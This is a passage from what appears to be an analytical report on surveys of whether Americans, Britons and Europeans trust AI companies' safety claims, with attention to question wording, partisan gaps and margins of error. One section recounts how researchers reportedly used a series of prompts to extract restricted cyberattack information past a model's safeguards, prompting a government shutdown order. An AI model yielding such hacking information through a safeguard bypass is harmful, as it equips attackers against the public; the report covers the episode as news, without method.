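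Asking people to pick one answer also splits support between similar answers. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports an online survey of 1,000 adults on 18 August 2026 that asked who should monitor AI safety. The most popular answer, with 23%, was a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. An industry coalition got 18%, an international board of industry experts 13%, and an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress 11%, while 20% were not sure. Just Capital, a non-profit that rates companies' conduct, attributes the 23% to daily AI users. But it gives the coalition's 18% once as the figure for daily users and once as the overall figure, with 29% for daily users, so all these percentages probably describe all adults.

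The agency was the most popular choice, but the three bodies made up of industry people got 42% between them. That doesn't prove Americans prefer industry oversight, because some who chose the association may have been attracted by the mention of Congress, and some who chose the board by the word "international" or "experts". But if the list had contained one industry body and three kinds of government agency, the industry body might have come first.

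Rating questions are usually the best way to measure how far people trust different sources on AI risk. Respondents answer the same question about each source, with the same answer options, in random order, and they can give two sources equal trust. The main drawback is that bored respondents give every source the same rating. Asking people to pick one source is more useful when two sources contradict each other, because nobody can believe both. Verasight, an American polling firm, had an opportunity to ask such a question in June 2026.

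### Anthropic against the US government

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff, so the company switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Fable was built on Mythos, with safeguards to keep users from Mythos's powerful hacking abilities. The government had learned of a way around those safeguards.

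The warning reportedly came from Amazon, whose researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the method was narrow and did not defeat the safeguards in general. Anthropic also thought it would work on other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the White House adviser David Sacks gave a different account, saying that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he had refused. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added new guardrails.

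Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, during the dispute, who they would trust more "to determine whether the model is safe" if they "had to pick". The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%. The other 56% chose "I'm not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion."

This is a more concrete question than most, because there was a particular model, and the two sides disagreed about how dangerous it was. But several things besides trust in companies could have affected the answers:

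- The government was issuing a warning and Anthropic a reassurance. A cautious person might side with whoever saw more danger, whatever they thought of the speaker. Anthropic had also argued earlier that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely, so people who believed that warning had a reason to doubt the reassurance.
- The government was not a neutral judge. In early March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Some respondents were probably taking sides in that quarrel, and Republicans leaned more heavily towards the government than the public as a whole did.
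- To "determine" whether a model is safe is partly a matter of authority. People may think that this is the government's job even if Anthropic knows more.

The question's contrast between government and company was also too simple, because researchers at another company, Amazon, had apparently found the problem. A respondent who trusted Amazon's engineers but distrusted politicians had no obvious answer.

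Verasight next asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Forty-nine percent chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% were not sure. At least a fifth of adults therefore had an opinion on the general principle but not on the Anthropic case. Much of the 56% reflects unfamiliarity with a week-old news story rather than indifference to who judges AI safety.

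### Leaving out people without an opinion

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) says in a headline that trust in the government's judgement of a model's safety is double the trust in Anthropic's. The ratio is right, but 56% of the sample chose neither. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), published two weeks later, reports that figure first.

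If *g* is the share who chose the government and *c* the share who chose the company, the government's share among people with an opinion is

g/(g + c) = 30/(30 + 14) = 68%.

Among the roughly 740 people who had an opinion, Anthropic's share is 32%. Excluding everyone else keeps the ratio between the two the same, but it makes a result that looked like widespread uncertainty look like a landslide. The smaller sample also raises the margin of error from 2.8 points to about 4.

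The 68% figure can be used to describe people who took a side, as long as the claim says so and gives the size of the group. "Of the 44% who took a side, about two-thirds chose the government" is a fair summary. It would be wrong to say that 68% of Americans trust the government more than Anthropic. The figure can also help in comparing this survey with one that made everyone take a side, although people who have to answer may guess.

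That last claim would assume that people without an opinion would divide in the same way as those with one once they knew the facts. Depending on how they divided, the government's support could be anywhere from 30% to 86%, and it would lose its majority if more than 64% of them sided with Anthropic. A swing of that size seems unlikely, but the two groups differ. Only 51% of the sample had heard of Claude, Anthropic's best-known product, so many of those without an opinion probably knew nothing about the company. Others may have followed the dispute closely and distrusted both sides, which was not an answer Verasight offered.

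Leaving out people with no opinion can also make a little-known company look popular. In Morning Consult's spring 2026 survey, 65% of people with an opinion of the Anthropic brand trusted it, but 73% of respondents had no opinion.

When people rate sources separately, excluding "I don't know" answers can change the order. In 2018, tech companies were ahead of "a non-profit AI research organization" by 44% to 40%, but 23% of respondents answered "I don't know" about the non-profit and only 12% did so about the companies. Among those who gave a rating, the non-profit was ahead by 52% to 51%, effectively a tie. The survey's example of a non-profit was OpenAI, now one of the companies whose credibility is in question.

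### Suspicion of the companies' motives

In the same June survey, Verasight told people that AI companies had proposed regulations for their own industry and asked why. Only 9% thought the companies mainly wanted to protect the public, while 43% thought they mainly wanted to benefit themselves. 15% thought both motives mattered equally, and 33% were not sure or did not know enough. People under 30 were the most suspicious, with 53% choosing self-interest.

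Of all the survey results, this one is the most relevant to integrity and concern for others, the two qualities on which raters gave the profit-minded neurologist lower scores in Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme's experiment. It is also somewhat relevant to warnings, because companies often use them to explain why regulation is necessary. Sacks has accused Anthropic of using warnings this way, calling it "regulatory capture" (a firm bending the rules to its own advantage) based on "fear-mongering".

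The wording may have raised the 43% somewhat. People who thought the companies self-interested had to choose an answer that also said how, by favouring established firms and blocking competition, but that explanation made the cynical answer more plausible. The opposite answer said that the companies were "genuinely trying to prevent harm", which is a stronger claim than that their motives are decent.

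People can also suspect a company's motives and still believe its claims. Around nine in ten people in the same survey were at least somewhat concerned about AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and power grids, and 85% about AI that humans can no longer control. Many of those who think the companies are self-serving must therefore share at least some of the worries the companies have expressed.

### The word "independent"

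Independent experts do well in both surveys that listed them under that name, with 72% in Gallup's and 43% in Anthropic's. Neither figure is for an actual organisation, so respondents could imagine whichever expert they liked. Describing the experts as "independent" also implied that they had nothing to gain, which a sceptic would want to check.

The 2018 survey suggests that companies can get higher trust ratings under a general label than by name. The Center for the Governance of AI asked about "tech companies" and five named firms. Confidence in tech companies to develop AI was 44%. Microsoft also got 44%, but Amazon got 40%, Google 39%, Apple 37% and Facebook 19%. The five firms averaged 36%, 8 points below the general category. People may think of the best members of a category when they rate it, but remember particular grievances when they see a name.

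Independent testers could suffer the same drop, or they could simply be unknown. METR has no scandal comparable to Facebook's, but few members of the public are likely to have heard of it, and a description of how it works would have to mention that the companies decide what it sees. A pollster could find out what the word is worth by giving four random groups the same question about different testers:

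1. "an organisation that tests AI systems"
2. "an independent organisation that tests AI systems"
3. "METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems"
4. "METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems using access that the companies provide"

A large gap between the first two would mean that people respond to the word itself. A drop in trust between the third and fourth would mean that people care about the actual relationship with the companies once they know of it. Trust in university researchers may depend less on a flattering adjective, since FLI's respondents ranked them first without one. But some academics who study AI take money from AI companies, and a survey that mentioned this might find less trust in them.

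### Support for outside testing

About 89% of adults in Verasight's survey supported requiring AI companies to submit their most powerful systems to independent, third-party review before release. This doesn't show that such reviews would make people more likely to believe the companies.

The question mentioned no cost or delay and had no "not sure" option, so people without a view had to support or oppose the idea. The same share, 89%, supported making companies publish safety test results, with no requirement that outsiders run the tests. If people wanted outside review mainly because they didn't believe the companies, it should have been more popular than disclosure. Equal support suggests that many respondents were approving of safety measures in general.

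A measure can also have wide support without being a high priority. When Anthropic asked people to choose the three things that would do most to ensure that AI benefits humanity, 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power, compared with 47% for holding companies legally liable for harm and 44% for putting safety ahead of growth.

Even people who want testing for the same reason may react differently to the results. Suppose a company says its new model is low-risk and an outside tester agrees. One supporter of testing now believes the company. Another believes the tester but still doubts any company claim that nobody has checked. A third suspects the company chose a friendly tester. The 89% includes all three, along with supporters who never hear the result.

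Just Capital came closer to asking about the effect. It found that 72% of Americans supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each release could be evaluated more carefully, but only 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. Trust in the models differs from belief in what the companies say about them, and people are not very good at predicting their own reactions. An experiment would provide better evidence if it showed some people a company's claim alone and others the same claim with an outside tester's confirmation.

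## Comparing Democrats, Republicans and independents

Most Democrats, Republicans and independents distrust AI companies on safety, though Republicans distrust them somewhat less. The parties have disagreed more about university scientists and federal officials. Each party tends to trust federal officials when it is in power. Since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in 2025, Republicans have come to view AI and some of the firms that make it more favorably, while Democrats have come to view them less favorably. The figures by party measure opinions of the companies' conduct and reputation, or of AI itself, rather than whether people believe what the companies say about risk.

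### Trust in the companies

The clearest party breakdown comes from *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll for the progressive campaign group Demand Progress. In November 2025 it asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted "the technology companies developing AI systems to adequately prioritize safety".

| Group | Trust | Distrust | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| Republicans | 18% | 58% | 24% |
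| Independents | 9% | 75% | 16% |

Republicans were more than twice as likely as Democrats to trust the companies, but most Republicans still distrusted them. Distrust was 20 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats, half because more of them trusted the companies and half because more of them were not sure.

Views of Elon Musk, the industry's most famous leader, are far more partisan. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), a survey from 1 to 5 October by a progressive polling project, found that 36% of Americans viewed him favourably and 56% unfavourably. Among Republicans, favourable views exceeded unfavourable ones by 31 points. Musk campaigned for Trump in 2024, so many respondents were probably thinking of his politics rather than of xAI, the AI developer he founded. Republicans viewed Meta's Mark Zuckerberg unfavourably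 by a net 12 points, compared with 26 points among the whole public. Most people didn't know Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Asking about "the leaders of AI companies" may therefore make respondents think of Musk, and so produce a wider party gap than asking about the companies would.

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 31% of Republican women and 29% of conservatives said they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with one in five adults overall. An independent tester who confirmed a company's safety claim would probably not persuade many people who trust nobody.

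### Trust in scientists and federal agencies

The best direct comparison of trust in companies and other institutions is in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020). The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey asked 2,700 adults in February and March 2020, during Trump's first term, how far they trusted twelve institutions to keep society's best interest in mind as AI developed. The table gives the share who trusted three of them at least somewhat. "Leaners" are people who call themselves independent but feel closer to one party.

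| Institution | Democrats | Democratic leaners | Independents | Republican leaners | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University scientists | 79% | 82% | 50% | 38% | 48% |
| The White House | 27% | 17% | 31% | 63% | 68% |
| Facebook | 32% | 19% | 27% | 19% | 31% |

Trust differed between Democrats and Republicans by 32 points for university scientists and 41 points for the White House, but by less than 1 point for Facebook. Calice and colleagues found that trust was generally consistent across the parties for the other institutions they listed, including Amazon, Apple and Google.

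The university repeated parts of this work in October 2025 with 2,519 adults. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 85% of Democrats, 84% of Republicans and 87% of independents thought AI at least somewhat risky for society. It also reports that the parties still differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but it gives no figures for that difference, so it is unclear whether the gap has grown or shrunk since 2020.

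Answers to the report's questions about research funding fit the earlier pattern. Among Democrats, 54% supported federal funding for AI research, compared with 45% of Republicans, a gap of nearly 10 points. The gap was 4 points for industry funding, which 57% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans supported. The report's tables are safer to quote than its summary, which contains a mistake. The summary gives the share who see at least some benefit to society as 84% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats, but in the table both are about 76%.

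Republicans' doubts about scientists are partly about politics. A 2024 Pew survey found that 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates, according to Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024). A Republican may accept a professor's account of what an AI model can do but object when the professor recommends a law.

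AI scientists seem to divide the parties less than climate scientists or scientists in general do. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports how a national random-sample panel rated all three groups on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. AI scientists came out worst overall, mainly because people thought their work was having unintended consequences. On that item they averaged 2.33 out of 5 in 2025, compared with 2.99 for climate scientists, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts*. But political ideology predicted views of climate science, and of science in general, much better than it predicted views of AI.

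This finding doesn't contradict the Wisconsin surveys, because the questions differ. Asking about "university scientists" invites people to judge universities, which many Republicans dislike, while "AI scientists" could include employees of companies such as OpenAI. Fathom (2025) avoided both terms and found that 56% of Americans trusted "independent subject matter experts" to govern AI, with consistent support across the parties. Pollsters who want both parties to judge a comparison source on its merits should probably leave universities out of its name.

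Trust in federal agencies depends heavily on who is president. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults in July and August, 49% of Republicans trusted federal agencies at least a moderate amount for information about the government, up from 26% in 2024. The share of Democrats who did fell from 72% to 41%, so Republicans went from 46 points below Democrats to 8 points above them. The report's summary describes the 49% and 41% as people with "a great deal or quite a bit" of trust, but in its chart the share with that much trust went from 8% to 9% among Republicans and from 30% to 12% among Democrats.

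Among the alternatives to the companies are university scientists and federal agencies. Democrats and Republicans have long differed in how much they trust university scientists. Their trust in federal agencies differed sharply in 2024 but barely in 2026. An agency that vouched for a company's safety claim would have reassured mostly Democrats in 2024, and slightly more Republicans than Democrats in 2026.

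### Who counts as an independent

Pollsters differ on how to classify leaners, the independents who lean towards a party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center counts them with that party, which left 157 independents among the 1,320 people in its summer 2026 survey. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) has 305 independents in a sample of 1,007, about two and a half times the proportion, which suggests that AIPI counts most leaners as independents.

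Counting leaners as independents rather than partisans can change a result considerably. In the 2020 survey, Democratic leaners trusted university scientists more than Democrats did, and Republican leaners trusted them less than Republicans did. Counting all the leaners as independents would have narrowed the measured party gap and made independents' average trust look middling, even though the group would have consisted largely of people who strongly disagreed with each other. Leaners on both sides were the most distrustful of Facebook, so counting them as independents would have made independents look more hostile to the company.

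### Margins of error for party gaps

A gap between two parties is much less certain than a poll's headline figure. Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll on AI company leaders interviewed 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.83. Quinnipiac's figure is larger because it includes the design effect, as Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) explains in its notes to a May survey, and the two numbers give the size of that effect:

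(3.5/2.83)² = 1.53.

Suppose that 360 of the respondents, or 30%, are Republicans and another 360 are Democrats. If the design effect is the same within each party, the margin for either group is

1.96 × √(1.53 × 0.25/360) = 6.4 points.

The margin for the gap between them combines the two groups' margins:

√(6.4² + 6.4²) = 9 points.

The margin of error for the difference between the two groups is less than 12.8 points, the sum of their separate margins, because a poll is unlikely to be off by the full margin in both groups and in opposite directions. Readers who check only whether the two groups' ranges overlap are in effect requiring a gap of 12.8 points, so they will dismiss some real differences.

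In a poll of this size, the 20-point gap in distrust that Demand Progress found would be far too large to be due to chance. The 10-point gap in trust would also exceed the margin of error, which is 9 points for shares near 50% but about 6 for shares of 8% and 18%. Demand Progress also had a bigger sample, which would reduce the margin to about 4 points if its party groups were in the usual proportions. These margins are only a rough guide because its respondents came from online panels.

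Other gaps could be due to chance. One is the 8-point difference between the parties on federal agencies in AP-NORC's 2026 poll, although the swings of more than 20 points within each party since 2024 are too large to be chance. In Annenberg's summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. That 5-point gap is within its margin of error of about 7 points, based on 643 Democrats, 515 Republicans and a design effect of 1.67. The estimate for Annenberg's 157 independents has a margin of about 10 points.

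The 31 percent figure for Republican women is well above the national one, and the result for conservatives points the same way, so Republican women are probably more likely than average to trust nobody. But a survey report that divides people by party, sex, age, education and ideology makes dozens of comparisons, and a few will look striking by chance. Someone picked out this group because its number was high, so a repeat of the survey would probably find a lower one.

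### Changes since Trump's return

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that Republicans have overtaken Democrats in their confidence in AI to act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had such confidence. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Overall confidence barely changed, at 46%, so the shift was not visible in the national figure. The surveys had 4,767 and 5,154 respondents, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, though neither sample was random.

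Republicans were already more trusting than Democrats on a related question a month after Trump took office. In the Cicero Institute's *2025 National AI Poll* (2025), 40% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats trusted AI applications to give them accurate information. YouGov (2026) also found Republicans more likely to trust AI in February 2026.

Both questions are about the technology, whereas the Axios Harris poll scores the reputations of well-known companies. It shows a similar shift for some of the firms. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of 1 point.

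Anthropic had spent part of 2026 in open conflict with the Trump administration, first over military uses of its models and later over whether its newest ones were safe. Loyalty to the president could lead Republicans to think better of OpenAI and worse of Anthropic. Verasight's June question about the second dispute fits this, since Republicans were more likely than the public overall to side with the government over Anthropic. But Anthropic's small party gap may also exist because few people know enough about the company to have a partisan view of it. In Navigator's survey, 83% were unfamiliar with Amodei. Either way, a party gap for "AI companies" may hide opposite reactions to individual firms.

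Navigator also found that the share of Republicans with a favourable view of AI rose from 47% in September 2026 to 54% in October, a few weeks after Trump held a summit with technology executives and argued that AI companies should regulate themselves. Unfavourable views fell from 48% to 39%, so net favourability rose by 16 points.

The summit may not explain the 7-point rise among Republicans. If each survey included about 360 Republicans, chance alone could produce a change of up to 9 points. The net figure shows a larger change, but subtracting one share from the other nearly doubles both the change and its margin of error. Republicans' net view had also been 17 points favourable in December 2025, so September may have been the unusual month.

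### Which party people trust on AI

In the same October survey, 32% of Americans trusted Democrats more on AI and 23% trusted Trump and the Republicans more. The largest group, 44%, trusted neither or was unsure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy.

Democrats had a bigger lead among registered voters in a poll from the same autumn, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). In that poll, 42% thought the Democratic Party would do a better job on AI and 29% thought the Republican Party would. Another 13% volunteered that there was no difference, and 16% gave no opinion. Only 29% therefore chose neither party, compared with 44% in Navigator's poll, probably because Quinnipiac didn't offer "no difference" as an answer. Navigator also named Trump in the Republican option, which may have put off some people who would have chosen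 the party alone.

People who trust a party on AI do not necessarily trust AI companies. Someone could prefer the Democrats because they expect the party to restrain the companies, and a Republican voter might want a Republican Congress to do the same.

### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

The reversal in the Rutgers survey is probably the strongest sign that opinion on AI will split along party lines. Voters often follow politicians they already support on unfamiliar subjects, and Trump has embraced the industry. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans also thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That gap is much larger than chance would explain, but it had not widened since the spring, when the figures were 77% and 53%.

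Most of the evidence that opinion on AI has not polarised comes from questions about worry. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Walter, one of the researchers behind the study of AI scientists, concluded that AI had not become political in the United States, "at least not yet" (quoted in TUN's *AI Perceived More Negatively Than Climate or General Science, Study Finds*).

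Pew's finding that the two parties are about equally concerned may describe only a temporary overlap. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, so the survey may have taken place while Republican concern was falling and Democratic concern was rising. Views of federal agencies show that a small gap between the parties can conceal large shifts in both. Surveys from 2026 would need to find the parties still level before anyone could call this a lasting agreement.

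Republicans' reluctance to follow Trump on AI is better evidence against polarisation. *Trump and AI* (2026), which gives results from 1,007 likely voters in September and names no sponsor, reports that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. It also reports that 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats prioritised safety over innovation in AI. The Rutgers survey found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans favoured strict regulation, even after a switch in which party had more confidence in AI.

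How often people use AI may matter more than how they vote. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), a Morning Consult poll from May, asked whose judgement on AI regulation people trusted more. The public preferred their member of Congress to the chief executive of an AI company, by 34% to 26%, while people who used AI several times a day preferred the chief executive, by 44% to 34%. The network concluded that America is not split on AI by party, but its release includes no party figures for this question, and several AI companies sponsored the gala where it presented the results. Only about 270 respondents were heavy users, so their preference for the chief executive over Congress could be due to chance. They were still more likely than the rest of the public to choose the chief executive, by a margin too large to be chance.

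On present evidence, party affects how strongly Americans distrust AI companies more than whether they distrust them. The partisan gap in trust has grown since 2024, both for AI itself and for firms such as OpenAI, but it is still much smaller than the gap in trust in university scientists was in 2020. It would be more likely to reach that size if the parties took clearly opposed positions on regulation, because the many voters who now trust neither party on AI would then have a reason to choose one.

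## What surveys in the United Kingdom and the European Union show

Britons trust university researchers, the National Health Service (NHS) and regulators more than technology companies, but they also rank the government near the bottom. In the EU, more people choose university scientists than company scientists as the best people to explain how new technology affects society. Pollsters in both places have mostly asked about personal data, rules or responsibility, and hardly any of their figures measure whether people believe what AI companies say about danger.

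### The UK government's tracker

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) regularly surveys attitudes to data and AI. For the fourth wave, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), the pollster Savanta interviewed 4,947 adults online between 15 July and 16 August 2024. It also telephoned a small sample of "digitally disengaged" people, who make very little use of digital technology. Savanta asked how far people trusted various organisations "to act in your best interest".

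| Organisation | Trust, online sample | Trust, digitally disengaged |
|---|---|---|
| NHS | 85% | 80% |
| Academic researchers | 76% | 42% |
| Researchers at pharmaceutical companies | 68% | 38% |
| Banks and other financial institutions | 68% | 63% |
| Regulators | 67% | – |
| Government | 38% | 22% |
| Social media companies | 33% | 6% |

The list did not include AI companies. The closest item was "big technology companies", which Savanta listed separately from social media companies. DSIT describes trust in how big technology companies handle data as relatively low, though not as low as for social media companies. Even an exact figure for big technology companies would be an uncertain guide to trust in AI companies. GlobeScan's *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets* reports that technology and computer companies have one of the best reputations of any sector in the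 UK, while AI companies rank lower.

The digitally disengaged trusted academics 34 points less than the online sample did, but trusted the NHS and banks only 5 points less. They may have had more contact with hospitals and banks than with universities. Interviewing by telephone could also explain some of the difference, since a person who has never thought about academic researchers can say so to an interviewer. Earlier waves had only about 200 telephone respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points, but a 34-point gap is too large to be chance. Polls that recruit and question people only online miss most of this group, so they probably overstate trust in academics a little.

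Trust in the government had risen from 31% in 2023. Savanta did the interviews just after the July 2024 general election, which brought a new party to power, so trust in the government is no more stable a benchmark in Britain than trust in federal agencies is in the United States.

The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* for 2022 found that trust in big technology companies had fallen since 2021, particularly among people who were most positive and knowledgeable about technology. Familiarity with the technology did not bring more trust in the firms that make it, which is a little like the American finding that people who knew more about AI preferred university researchers to company staff as a source of guidance.

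### Data handling and danger

Most of the tracker is about data. People said whether they trusted each organisation to keep data safe, use it to improve services, use it to benefit society, let individuals decide how it is used, and be open about what is done with it. A firm could do all of these well and still say something wrong, or nothing at all, about what its AI model might do.

The answers are arguably still useful. DSIT found that trust on these tasks largely follows overall trust in the organisation, and the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI, Wave 4*, a summary from the government team behind the tracker, draws the same conclusion. People seem to apply their general opinion of an organisation to whatever the pollster asks, and they would probably apply it to a statement about AI risk as well.

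But trust can differ considerably when the question is more specific. While 85% trusted the NHS to act in their best interest, 69% trusted it to be open about its use of data. The government showed the opposite pattern: 38% trusted it in general and 48% trusted it to keep their data safe. A question about danger could easily shift trust by as much, and the data questions don't show in which direction.

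A newer official survey shows that even two questions about data can give different results. DSIT (2026) received usable answers from 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026. It drew addresses at random, and about 21% of the adults living at them took part. Respondents were more comfortable with the government using data to find patterns and trends (72%) than with businesses doing so (54%). When the purpose was making better decisions and delivering services, the figure was 77% for both.

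Questions about data therefore show how organisations rank in public trust more reliably than they show how many people trust each one, and even the ranking can depend on the task. The tracker's question about openness is the most relevant to statements about risk because it concerns what an organisation tells the public. On that question, 30% trusted social media companies and 41% trusted the government.

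### Responsibility for safe AI

The best-designed British survey on AI alone is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). The institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, carried it out with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They invited 5,650 members of a panel recruited by random sampling, and 3,513 answered between 25 October and 24 November 2024. The 62% response rate is high, but it leaves out people who declined to join the panel.

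The survey asked who should be "most responsible for ensuring AI is used safely". 58% of respondents chose an independent regulator, and 58% chose the companies developing AI. The report's summary says that 58% of people believe both should be responsible, which sounds as if the same people chose both. The two figures add up to 116%, so they show only that at least 16% of respondents did.

People under 45 chose companies more often than regulators, while people over 55 did the opposite. The institute suggests that this may reflect how far each generation trusts them. It may, but "responsible" can also mean "to blame", and someone who thinks AI companies are dishonest could want to hold them responsible for that reason. The 58% therefore doesn't measure how many people would believe what a company says.

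The researchers also asked how important it was for the government or regulators, and not just private companies, to have certain powers. These included the power to get safety information from developers and the power to stop the use of a harmful product, which 88% thought important. People who fully believed what the companies said would have less reason to want a regulator to see their safety information, but they might still want it as a precaution.

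### The follow-up poll and the polls of 2026

The institute polled 1,928 UK adults in late 2025, this time only about regulation. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, reports that 51% did not trust "large technology companies, including social media companies, to act in the public interest". Parker is an associate director of the institute, which favours stronger AI regulation. The institute's press release, as reposted by the blog Mr Branding (2025), gives separate distrust figures of 51% for large technology companies, 59% for the government and 69% for social media companies. If the press release is right, Parker's wording combines two separate survey items, and more people distrusted the government than large technology companies. The remaining 49% will have included some people who were neutral or unsure.

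In the same poll, 89% agreed that AI products should wait for proof of their safety, "even if this slows things down", while only 38% agreed with the opposite statement, that it is important to keep up with other countries "even if this means lighter rules". A tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented would raise both figures, so it can't explain the 51-point gap. The result doesn't show who respondents thought should prove that the products are safe. Some of the 89% might accept a company's own test results, and others only a regulator's. The 82% who supported mandatory safety testing could also have had either in mind.

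British polls from 2026 also did not measure whether people believe technology firms about AI safety. Ipsos' *The British reserve* found that 37% of Britons trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data. ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK* reports a survey by the consultancy EY in which 43% trusted companies to manage data connected with AI and 41% trusted government agencies to do so. Both questions were about companies that use AI, which now include supermarkets and insurers.

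Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, based on a YouGov poll of 2,911 people, reports that 63.5% want to curb the "unchecked power" of the American billionaires whose companies make AI. If respondents saw the words "unchecked power", the phrase probably raised the result, since few people would defend such power. Support was 90% among Green voters, 73% among Labour voters, 55% among Reform UK voters and 47% among Conservatives, though Diffusion calls the view bipartisan. Respondents could also want to limit the billionaires' power and still believe their warnings about AI.

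Many Britons seem to share the worry behind those warnings. In December 2025 YouGov found that 75% were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. Quinnipiac later found that a similar share of Americans, 73%, were concerned about human survival. Only 18% of the British respondents trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions. That question measured trust in the technology rather than in AI companies, and a company that warned against letting AI act alone would be agreeing with the respondents who lacked that trust.

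Public bodies that use AI face similar doubts. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reports that 40% of more than 2,000 adults trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. Low trust in a company's use of AI may therefore reflect distrust of AI as much as distrust of the company.

### Scientists in universities and in companies

Some surveys about science, unlike most AI polls, compare trust in people who do the same job for different employers. For *Public Attitudes to Science*, Ipsos asked 5,281 UK adults aged 16 or over between February and July 2025 how far they trusted scientists to follow the rules and regulations of their profession. According to Ipsos' *Views on scientists and researchers*, 87% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in scientists at universities, 69% in those working for the government, 60% in those at pharmaceutical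 companies and 48% in those at other private companies.

Trust in scientists who work for private companies is therefore 39 points lower than trust in those who work for universities. The question was about scientists' conduct and did not mention AI, but the gap is probably the best British evidence that people trust experts less when they work for a company.

Trust in private-company scientists had fallen 9 points from 57% in 2019. In between, Ipsos switched from interviews in people's homes to a mainly online survey, and people often give kinder answers face to face. But that effect should have lowered trust in all scientists, and trust in university scientists barely changed, so some of the fall is probably real. Times Higher Education's *Distrust in institutions doesn’t extend to science or universities* (2026) reports that people in a July 2026 survey of 4,173 still thought highly of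 British scientists in general, although they viewed universities less favourably.

The European Commission's Eurobarometer survey *European citizens’ knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) reports on interviews with 34,207 people between 12 September and 10 October 2024, including 26,510 in the EU, according to Commission figures. Interviewers asked who is best qualified to explain the impact of scientific and technological developments on society, and people could choose more than one answer. Scientists at universities or government-funded organisations got 57%, scientists at industrial or privately funded ones got 39%, and doctors got 26%.

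Company scientists did fairly well here, with about two-thirds as many mentions as university scientists. The word "qualified" probably helped them because it suggests expertise, the quality on which the profit-minded neurologist in Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme's experiment lost least. Company scientists fell further behind on Ipsos' question about following rules, which was closer to integrity. The two surveys had different formats and covered different countries, so this is only a likely explanation. The 39% also doesn't show that Europeans would believe an AI company, since the question was about scientists across all of science and technology, not firms or their executives.

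In response to another Eurobarometer question, half of EU respondents agreed that "we can no longer trust scientists to tell the truth" about controversial issues because they depend more and more on money from industry. Only 21% disagreed. Of all the British and European survey results, this is the closest to the suspicion that AI companies face, because it links money to what people say, not just to how they behave.

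The 50% is likely to be too high, however, because people were responding to a statement and this survey shows signs of agreement bias. In the survey, 68% agreed that scientists should intervene in political debate, and 42% agreed that they should not. If the same people answered both questions, at least 10% agreed with two opposite statements. A majority (63%) also thought that "honest" described scientists well. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 50%, because a person can think scientists are honest by nature and still doubt what they say when industry is paying.

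The survey's questions on AI covered jobs, how well informed people felt, and trust in research that uses AI. 30% agreed that AI and automation would create more jobs than they eliminate, and 40% disagreed. AI companies often make this forecast, but the statement did not attribute it to them, so the answers show only what people think will happen.

### Differences between member states

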